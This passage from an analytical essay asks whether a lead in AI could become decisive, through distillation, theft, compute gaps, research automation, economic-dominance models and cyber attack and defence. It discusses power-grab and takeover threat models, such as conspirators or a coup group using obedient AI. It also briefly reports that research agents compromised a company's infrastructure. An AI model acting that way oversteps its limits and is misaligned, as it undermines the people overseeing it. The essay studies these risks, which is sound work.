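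Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because they depend on people and institutions that would not speed up with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also didn't think hoarding would bankrupt the leader, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

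Critics argued that a project that hoards its discoveries earns nothing from them, while competitors that sell theirs can buy more chips. In an economy growing as fast as Kokotajlo assumed, the backers who could afford the largest project one year might be comparatively poor three years later. A company could avoid this by selling the use of its model without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could instead fund a secret project by taxing the growing economy.

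Another objection was that the 30-year figure came from great powers, which already held a sizeable share of the world's resources. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one part in 100,000 of the world economy, and would have to double nearly 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had started with an even smaller share of the income and population around him.

The historical comparisons also drew criticism. One reader thought the Germany of 1939, if sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the industry of the time could not have supplied its tanks. The same reader estimated that the United States had a technological lead of about 30 years in Afghanistan, yet it still suffered a political defeat there. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated,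 but he doubted that a company could do the same.

Kokotajlo later found a more basic error that he thinks his critics missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared two projects that hoard everything to identical cars accelerating down a slip road three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first.

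If most discoveries are public, the lead in time shrinks. In Kokotajlo's car analogy, public research is a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration. Suppose the leader has hoarded 12 ideas and each project gains one idea a month, so the lead is 12 months. If published research raises both projects to ten ideas a month, the leader still has 12 extra ideas, but the follower can gain that many in 1.2 months. The lead needed for conquest also shrinks by a factor of ten, from 30 years to 3, so the leader is no closer to a decisive advantage than before.

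Kokotajlo wrote, "My original argument was wrong," though he still believed that shorter leads would be enough when progress was faster. He also thought a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. He pictured such a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

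A reader replied that a project can hoard more discoveries if it makes them faster and keeps secrets as well as before. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was not sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. Their exchange left open how much of the leader's progress comes from work that others cannot see or copy.

### How followers catch up

Much of the followers' advantage in Kokotajlo's comparison comes from researchers who publish their results or change employers and take what they know with them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that talented people still moved between leading laboratories and between countries, and that many of the best models had open weights. They also cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that extra chips and data bring diminishing returns. If so, the leader needs more resources to advance than a follower needs to catch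 up.

The leader can help its rivals by selling access to its models. The sales fund its next model, but they also allow rivals to use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival sends the stronger model many tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It still needs chips for this training, and it never sees the stronger model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. But it avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

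In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions and systematically collect answers. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and was asking for laws against the practice. On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

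Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers catch up. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

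*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding in mid-2026. Imitation alone would not easily put a follower in first place, so the ranking is evidence that Chinese developers have strengths of their own. It is not conclusive, because a company can distil a stronger model and then improve on the result.

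A follower can distil only models it can query. If the leader uses a new model privately for two months before selling access, and the follower then needs three months to distil it, the follower is five months behind the leader's best system. Conspirators inside the leading company would have the full five-month lead.

Theft can close even that gap, because a thief can copy a model's weights before the model is released. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, on which only the highest protects against the most determined operations by well-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could infiltrate American laboratories almost trivially and would steal their key algorithms unless security improved. His prediction of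 a decisive American lead therefore depends on security that he said the laboratories lacked.

A thief also needs enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skill to improve it. One of Kokotajlo's readers thought a few months might be too short for a thief to learn to use stolen code as well as its developers do. Another expected learning to speed up along with everything else.

Theft by a foreign state does little to protect people from a power grab at home. If China copies an American company's best model, it may catch up with the United States, but American courts and soldiers are no better equipped to stop conspirators inside the company.

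### What keeps a lead in place

Chips are harder to copy than ideas. Anthropic cites an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's plans, which found that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that American AI developers would have about 11 times as much computing power as Chinese developers if the United States tightened its restrictions. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

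An elevenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of about 21 months if effective compute doubles every six months and the two sides are otherwise equal. If it doubles every month, the same advantage gives a lead of only three and a half months. Faster progress therefore shortens the time lead that extra chips provide, unless those chips also speed up the leader's progress. Anthropic argues that they do, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. If AI increasingly does the research, the company can also use its extra chips to run more AI systems as researchers.

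Advanced chips also reach China despite American export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American export law did not cover this because it regulates the sale of chips, not remote access to them.

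Automation could make secrets easier to keep. A laboratory whose AI does most of the research can share its methods with fewer people, which leaves competitors fewer researchers to hire away. This would reduce the leaks and staff moves that have helped followers so far. It would also leave fewer employees who could notice and report a plot.

But AI systems that do research also create security problems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, and for two weeks it paused one kind of training on the models it planned to release.

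Aschenbrenner suggested that a leader might have to delay by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, and argued that a two-month lead would leave no margin for this. A three-month lead would leave only a little more. A leader that paused to make sure it could control its AI might be overtaken before it finished.

### How large the leads are now

The research organisation Epoch AI compares models by combining many tests into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported scores of 169 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A single release can change the order of companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in early September, had scored 157.

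Converting three points into time requires knowing how fast scores are rising. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pair of forum comments, used a trend of 29 points a year from METR's chart of Anthropic's models on a related index. At that rate, three points is a little over five weeks. The conversion is rough because it applies one company's trend to the gap between other companies, but it suggests that Google was weeks behind rather than many months.

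Most estimates of the gap between the United States and China are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that Chinese models performed 6 per cent behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in the gap appearing small. Anthropic also had an interest, in American policy, when it estimated in May that American systems were at least several months ahead.

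The fall in the gap from 10 or 15 per cent to 3 may overstate how much China has caught up. As two models approach full marks on a test, the difference between their scores has to shrink, even if one would do far better on harder questions. If one model answers 97 per cent of the questions correctly and another 94 per cent, their scores differ by about 3 per cent, but the second makes twice as many mistakes.

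Open-weight models are further behind. In October, the best of them on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which scored 160, while the best closed models had reached 171. GLM-5.3 scored between two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart put the gap at six to seven months, but warn that some scores came from only a few tests.

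The gap between closed and open-weight models may be larger in ordinary work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, with one attempt at each and no human help. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. A court or a small country that relied on an open-weight model could be at a greater disadvantage than a lag of six or seven months suggests.

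### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All these gaps would matter more if AI had begun to speed up AI research. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which published its latest figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, working without human intervention, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied greatly by type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

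If the agents removed 46 per cent of researchers' work and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.85, times as much. The multiple for March would have been 1.3. But researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and probably choose ones that agents do well, so the agents' share of all research work is likely to be smaller. People also have to check the agents' work and repair the failures. On the other hand, agents can help with tasks they cannot finish alone.

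More work does not produce proportionally more progress. OpenAI acknowledged in its September report that the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck, and that experiments need chips as well as researchers. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour, and its researchers were running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But its stock of chips had also grown, so the increase in experiments cannot all be credited to the agents.

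Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Use has kept growing since then. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's heaviest users were running up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, and that the company still described humans as central to AI development.

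Critics think the most widely cited forecasts predict faster progress than these results show. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with projections based on METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents completed in practice, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents completed. Naam also found that the length of tasks agents could complete in practice grew much more slowly than projected between June and October. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that such work remains hard for the best agents. The researchers, who are known for their position in the debate over self-improving AI, called the finding tentative and had brought in collaborators who did not all share their views.

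There are also signs of real acceleration. METR's chart of Anthropic's models shows faster progress around the arrival of Mythos, though METR argued against reading it as a single jump. dprkay thought the data fitted a large jump followed by progress about 1.63 times as fast as before, and attributed the faster pace partly to Anthropic's internal use of the model. There are so few models and so little published data that other trends would also fit.

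Even if all AI progress now ran 1.85 times as fast, the effect on a lead would depend on where the extra speed came from. With a three-month lead and a six-month doubling time, the ratio between the leader and its rival is 1.4. If each company speeds up through its own agents, the lead stays at three months and the ratio rises to 1.9. If both speed up because of published research or models that anyone can buy, the ratio stays at 1.4 and the lead falls to about seven weeks.

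The leader gains most if it alone has the faster agents. In six months it would make progress that would have taken 11 months at the old pace, and its lead would grow from three months to eight. But a follower on the same path would have similar agents after three months unless the leader found a way to stop it from building them.

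## Whether an early lead can become economic dominance

Even if rivals copy a leader's AI within months, the leader could use those months to get richer and spend the money on staying ahead. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson examined how far this could go. A country that came to produce nearly all the world's output might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

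### Why the larger economy might grow faster

Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, but Davidson expects growth to stop being steady once AI and robots can do both cognitive and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, whose output would pay for more workers still, so growth would keep speeding up. He represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

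Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output and t is the time in years. The economy's growth rate is a constant, k, times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose k = 0.1, and the leader starts with an output of 1 and the follower with 0.8. At first the leader grows at 10 per cent a year and the follower at 8 per cent. After five years their outputs are 2 and 1.33, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.25 to 1.5. After nine years they are 10 and 2.86, a ratio of 3.5. At ten years the leader's output would be infinite, so the equation can apply only until something slows growth.

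The follower in this example is always two and a half years behind, because it takes that long to reach the leader's starting output and then follows the same path. As with effective compute, the lead in time stays the same while the gap in output widens. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's. If both economies grow at 3 per cent a year, the country is 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead is worth seven doublings, and the country's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

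Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest of production. Coey (2026) cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In that paper, output is 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Those estimates may prove far too conservative, but the argument about weak links still applies to near-human-level AI. A system that can do a lawyer's work but cannot staff a factory leaves many weak links in place, so Davidson's feedback loop would not yet be complete.

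### What the leader would need

Countries trade with each other, so a trading bloc may outgrow a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained the same AI at once, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

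He thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73 per cent of the total. The same rise would give China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and a country starting at 1 per cent has much more room to multiply its share.

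A lead of a few months would probably not be enough for economic dominance. Suppose the United States starts with 25 per cent of world output and alone has the new AI for six months, while output elsewhere stays constant. To reach half of world output, it would have to triple its economy in that time, doubling it about every four months. Davidson estimates that soon after AI reaches human level, the stock of factories, machines and robots would take about a year to double. If American output doubled at that pace, the country's share would rise only to 32 per cent in six months.

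An alliance could start from a stronger position. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output. The alliance would fall below half if it lost any one of them.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on specialised suppliers in many other countries. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept a temporary loss of output if trade stopped, because an economy that doubles every year or faster would recover quickly. If every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share of the total. It could also separate its economy from the others gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

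This reply depends on both sides losing the same fraction of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of world output and its production falls to a third of its former level, while the other countries trade enough among themselves to keep two-thirds of theirs. The leader's share then drops to 43 per cent, and the rest of the world is on course to outgrow it.

Davidson takes diffusion, the spread of AI's economic gains to other countries, more seriously than the other objections. If AI makes cognitive work abundant, factories, raw materials and physical labor become the scarce inputs, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn more by selling to foreign manufacturers than by selling only at home. In his example, American AI shows German workers how to build better robots in German factories. If several AI companies compete for the business,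 the German firms may keep most of the gains, and Germany also has the robots, which can build more robots there.

Each such sale enriches the company that makes it but reduces its country's future share of world output. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable deals, against the wishes of its own companies. Davidson thinks a group of allies might do so to keep authoritarian states behind, and that export controls on AI chips are a first step. He also thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might do so, using obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. Economic dominance would then extend power the group already had.

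Copying may also do less for poorer countries than it did in the past. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel) points out that poor countries have caught up by importing machines and know-how that made their underused workers more productive. If machines can do all the work, this advantage disappears, and countries' incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. This would preserve existing gaps but not by itself widen them. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper (Imam and Temple, 2026), concludes that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends less on access to AI than on capacity.

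Trammell and Patel also note that investors in an automated economy could build almost anywhere, because they would no longer need a skilled local workforce. The country that attracts the most capital might then outgrow the rest. That country could be the leader in AI or a follower with lower taxes.

Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government can stop regions from breaking away.

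He concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output and made a concerted effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort or whether it would work. If growth stopped at the limits of technology, followers would eventually catch up. But a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

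### Kokotajlo's stronger claim

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about diffusion in comments on the essay. He repeated his 2019 argument that leaks and copying would not keep pace with faster progress, so a new product would be obsolete by the time a rival had taken it apart and learned to make it.

On this view, even a small country (Kokotajlo's example was Israel) could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Kokotajlo assumed AI would progress as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within about a year.

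Davidson asked why copying would be so slow if the copiers had powerful AI too. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining only one side having superintelligence, or at least having much more advanced AI than the other. Davidson accepted that, in a scenario that fast, six months could multiply effective compute by about a million, and that followers might be unable to copy in time. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether rivals would still have similar AI. Kokotajlo's claim is about a superhuman lead, so it gives little support to the idea that a leader could outgrow rivals whose AI is nearly as good.

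Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about suppliers. Davidson argued that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months, and deal with the second-place company instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff, or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson replied that even then, rebuilding what ASML has would take many months. A second AI company that is only slightly behind would thus strengthen every supplier's bargaining position.

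### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson considers a company that gains a temporary monopoly on the best AI. It would control nearly all of the world's cognitive work, but it would also need factories, machines and robots. He estimates that the world's stock of these is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy.

The company would therefore have to build its own physical capital before its monopoly ended. Davidson supposes it acquires $1 trillion of this capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than everyone else has. If it doubles once a year, as he expects soon after AI reaches human level, it grows to only $1.7 trillion.

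Davidson later decided that the calculation should start after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software. The company would then have more capable AI and more time to experiment with robots, which made the outcome more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it. One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can forbid sales that help competitors. But it would have to keep its own government from stepping in while it built an industrial base that could be used to make weapons.

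### RAND's model

Davidson discusses copying but leaves it out of his equation. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), which the American research organisation RAND published in February, includes it in a model of two competing blocs. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening an early lead, until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes the direction of the gap, so a leader can have this advantage while still only slightly ahead. A leader that has it cannot necessarily force anyone to obey.

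The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower: in the quality of their technology (Δx), in how widely they use AI (Δz), and in the hardware that runs it (Δh). Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. Δy is the gap in income. The gaps change at these rates:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

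dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range Sytsma sampled |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | the leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | how the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if followers catch up, positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying | −0.30 to 0.50 |
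| λz, λh | how fast the deployment and hardware gaps close by themselves | −0.36 to −0.09 and −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | how much wider use of AI improves the technology, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | how much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | how much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

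If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the income gap is Δx + Δz. The gap takes longer to appear if investment responds slowly.

Once the head start has ended, φ, ξ and ψ are zero. With plentiful hardware, the technology and deployment gaps then depend only on each other:

dΔx/dt = λx Δx + β Δz

dΔz/dt = ρ Δx + λz Δz

To see whether the gaps shrink, suppose that both change at the same proportional rate r. Putting rΔx and rΔz on the left-hand sides and combining the two equations gives

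(r − λx)(r − λz) = βρ

This quadratic has two real solutions for r, which add up to λx + λz and multiply to λxλz − βρ. The lead fades only if both solutions are negative, which requires

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

The product βρ measures the strength of a loop in which better technology leads to wider use, which in turn improves the technology. The lead fades if the forces that close the gaps in technology and use are stronger than this loop.

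In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, progress in AI stalls, with λx and λz both at −0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. The lead fades because λxλz (0.0625) is greater than βρ (0.005). In another case, λx and λz are both −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead compounds because λxλz (0.04) is less than βρ (0.81). The table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's if Δx and Δz both start at 0.05 and hardware is plentiful.

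| Years | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 27 |

In the second case, the technology gap would shrink by 18 per cent a year if nothing else affected it. The lead compounds anyway, so in this model a leader can become dominant without AI that speeds up its own development. But nobody has measured β or ρ for advanced AI, and 0.9 is near the top of the range. A real economy would also run short of chips and electricity long before it grew this fast.

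When hardware is scarce, the leader's income matters more. Richer blocs can build more data centres, which let them use more AI, learn more from it and earn more. If investment is fast and the technology gap would otherwise close, the lead compounds when βμ > λx(λh + μ). With λx = −0.1, λh = −0.2 and β = 0.5, the lead fades if μ is 0.02, because the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.018. It compounds if μ is 0.05, because the two sides are then 0.025 and 0.015. Sytsma treats these values of μ as roughly equivalent to spending 2 and 5 per cent of national output on AI infrastructure. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 was about 0.4 per cent of output.

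### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with coefficients drawn at random from the ranges above, and with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two blocs start with equal incomes, reaching that ratio requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. With a tenth of its annual income, a leader that rich could buy hardware worth as much as the follower produces in ten years.

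| Head start | Lead fades (fast investment) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (fast investment) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 58% |

The length of the head start mainly affects how large the gap becomes within 20 years and has little effect on whether the lead fades. In the remaining runs, the lead compounds but does not reach 100-fold. The leader in those runs is on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years, so many leads that count as decisive in this model are still small by then.

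Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 per cent had a positive λx, which means that AI progress reinforced itself. Another 80 runs reached the gap mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two did so through the loop between technology and deployment alone. In a shorter article about the model, Sytsma gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

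Sytsma also tested two ways the follower could try to prevent a 100-fold gap if it waited until the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", it limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

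| Response | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When AI progress reinforces itself, even strong denial usually comes too late to prevent the 100-fold gap. In the runs where it fails, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years. If the follower acts much earlier, strong denial prevents the gap about 25 per cent of the time. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. But without self-reinforcing progress, strong denial works almost equally well across a range of early starting points, and its strength makes a very large difference. The results for those cases come from only about 80 runs.

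Sytsma represents each response by changing the coefficients, and assumes that the response costs the follower nothing and provokes no retaliation. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might be unable to cut off the leader's chips unless it or its allies controlled an essential supplier.

### How far to trust the result

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma sampled, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made 62.5 per cent of draws positive. Because λz is always negative, any positive λx makes λxλz negative, and the lead cannot fade. Within his ranges, this also holds when hardware is scarce. At most 37.5 per cent of runs could therefore have ended with the lead fading, whatever the other coefficients were.

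About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others and 51 per cent of all runs. Someone who accepts all the other assumptions but gives self-reinforcing progress a 10 per cent chance should put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 per cent.

The ranges for β and ρ also favour the leader. If hardware were always plentiful, about 86 per cent of the draws with a negative λx would still produce a compounding lead, because βρ is usually larger than λxλz. Sytsma chose these ranges to cover many possibilities and did not base them on evidence.

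The upper limit for λx has a different problem. Sytsma derived it from estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, assuming that half of that progress matters and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying. The result, about 0.5, is the number of units the technology gap would grow each year. But the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, Δx. The two growth figures match only when Δx is 1, which means the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the leader's edge were much smaller, the same λx would widen the gap far more slowly.

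At the average values of φ and ξ, a three-month head start with fast investment makes the leader about 1.3 times as rich as the follower, even without any feedback. A 24-month head start makes it about seven times as rich, so the three-month runs are the better guide to what happens when rivals have similar AI.

Sytsma's earlier *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) suggests how unequal the two sides would have to be for a 100-fold gap. It compares economies that use AI agents as autonomous workers with economies that use AI only as a tool. The first group had a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more where agents made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce. If both blocs automated their research to that extent, neither would have this advantage.

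In the model, a lead can compound even if the follower is only a short time behind. Suppose AI research doubles in speed every two years and the follower stays three months behind. The technology gap then also doubles every two years, which is equivalent to a λx of about 0.35. The leader would meet the definition of a decisive economic advantage for as long as this lasted, even though the follower reached each of the leader's achievements three months later.

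Sytsma acknowledges several other simplifications. The model's coefficients stay constant, although followers might copy faster as a wider gap gave them more to gain. In that case, the lead would level off at a very large but finite size. He assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, though he finds that dropping this assumption does not rule out dominance. The model has only two blocs, so it leaves out alliances, including an alliance against the leader that could hold more than half of world output. It also leaves out war, so the follower never uses force to avoid being outgrown.

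Sytsma also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. A leader that lost control of its best systems might have to shut them down, and the follower could catch up during the repairs.

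## Cyber attack and defence when both sides have strong AI

A few months' lead is seldom enough for economic dominance, because factories and robots take time to build, but hacking is much faster. Software copies instantly at almost no cost, and millions of computers run the same few operating systems and browsers, so a single flaw that only the attacker knows about can give access to a large share of them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that AI will bring easy victories in war, but considers hacking the field where AI could most plausibly far outperform people.

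Weisiger still expects existing precautions to limit the damage. Operators keep some critical systems disconnected from outside networks, and Weisiger thinks an AI could not reliably get around this. No cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even though Russia has had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine. But conspirators might need to disable much less than a whole society. If soldiers are already on their way to a parliament, cutting off its communications for one night could be enough.

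### The defender's advantages

Software companies can read their own source code, which outsiders often cannot. They can search it for flaws as often as they like, whereas an attacker who probes a live network may set off an alarm. A single fix protects everyone who installs it. If AI developers cooperate, defenders can also start using a new model before attackers get it.

But a defender has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Suppose a program has n serious flaws, and that the attacker finds each with probability a and the defender with probability d. If the defender immediately fixes whatever it finds, the chance that the attacker has a way in is

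p = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^n

The table uses a program with 20 flaws.

| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender finds | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 99% | 18% |
| 90% | 99% | 17% |
| 99% | 90% | 88% |

If both sides get better at finding flaws together, the attacker's chance of success rises at first and then falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied this kind of joint growth in 2019, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). Once both sides are good, the defender's thoroughness matters far more than the attacker's. A defender that finds 99 per cent of flaws faces almost the same danger from an attacker that finds 90 per cent as from one that finds 99. If the defender finds only 90 per cent instead of 99, the attacker's chance of success rises from 18 to 88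 per cent.

When both sides are poor at finding flaws, the attacker's skill matters more. If the defender finds 1 per cent of flaws, an attacker who improves from finding 1 per cent to finding 10 per cent raises its chance of success from 18 to 88 per cent.

The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both sides used the same model, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. A leader whose model recognises a kind of flaw that other models miss would do better than the figures in the table.

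### The race between attack and repair

After finding a flaw, the defender has to write a fix and get it installed, while the attacker has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The number of days for which a system is open to attack is

exposure = L + (D + R + I) − (A + X)

The attacker gets a good enough model L days before the defender, then takes A days to find a flaw and X days to build an attack. Once the defender has a good enough model, it takes D days to find the same flaw, R days to write a fix and I days to install it. The fix arrives before the attack if L + D + R + I is less than A + X.

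With D and A both at 10, R at 10 and X at 5, exposure is L + I + 5.

| Who gets the model first | Days to install the fix | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| both at once | 60 | 65 |
| both at once | 2 | 7 |
| attacker, by 90 days | 60 | 155 |
| attacker, by 90 days | 2 | 97 |
| defender, by 90 days | 60 | none |
| defender, by 90 days | 120 | 35 |

In this model, each day's delay in installing a fix does as much harm as a day of the attacker's lead. If finding, fixing and attacking each take one day, exposure equals the attacker's lead plus the installation time (L + I). Better AI shortens most of the other steps, but installation also depends on managers, working hours and old equipment. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who delay installing it may be in more danger after its release than before.

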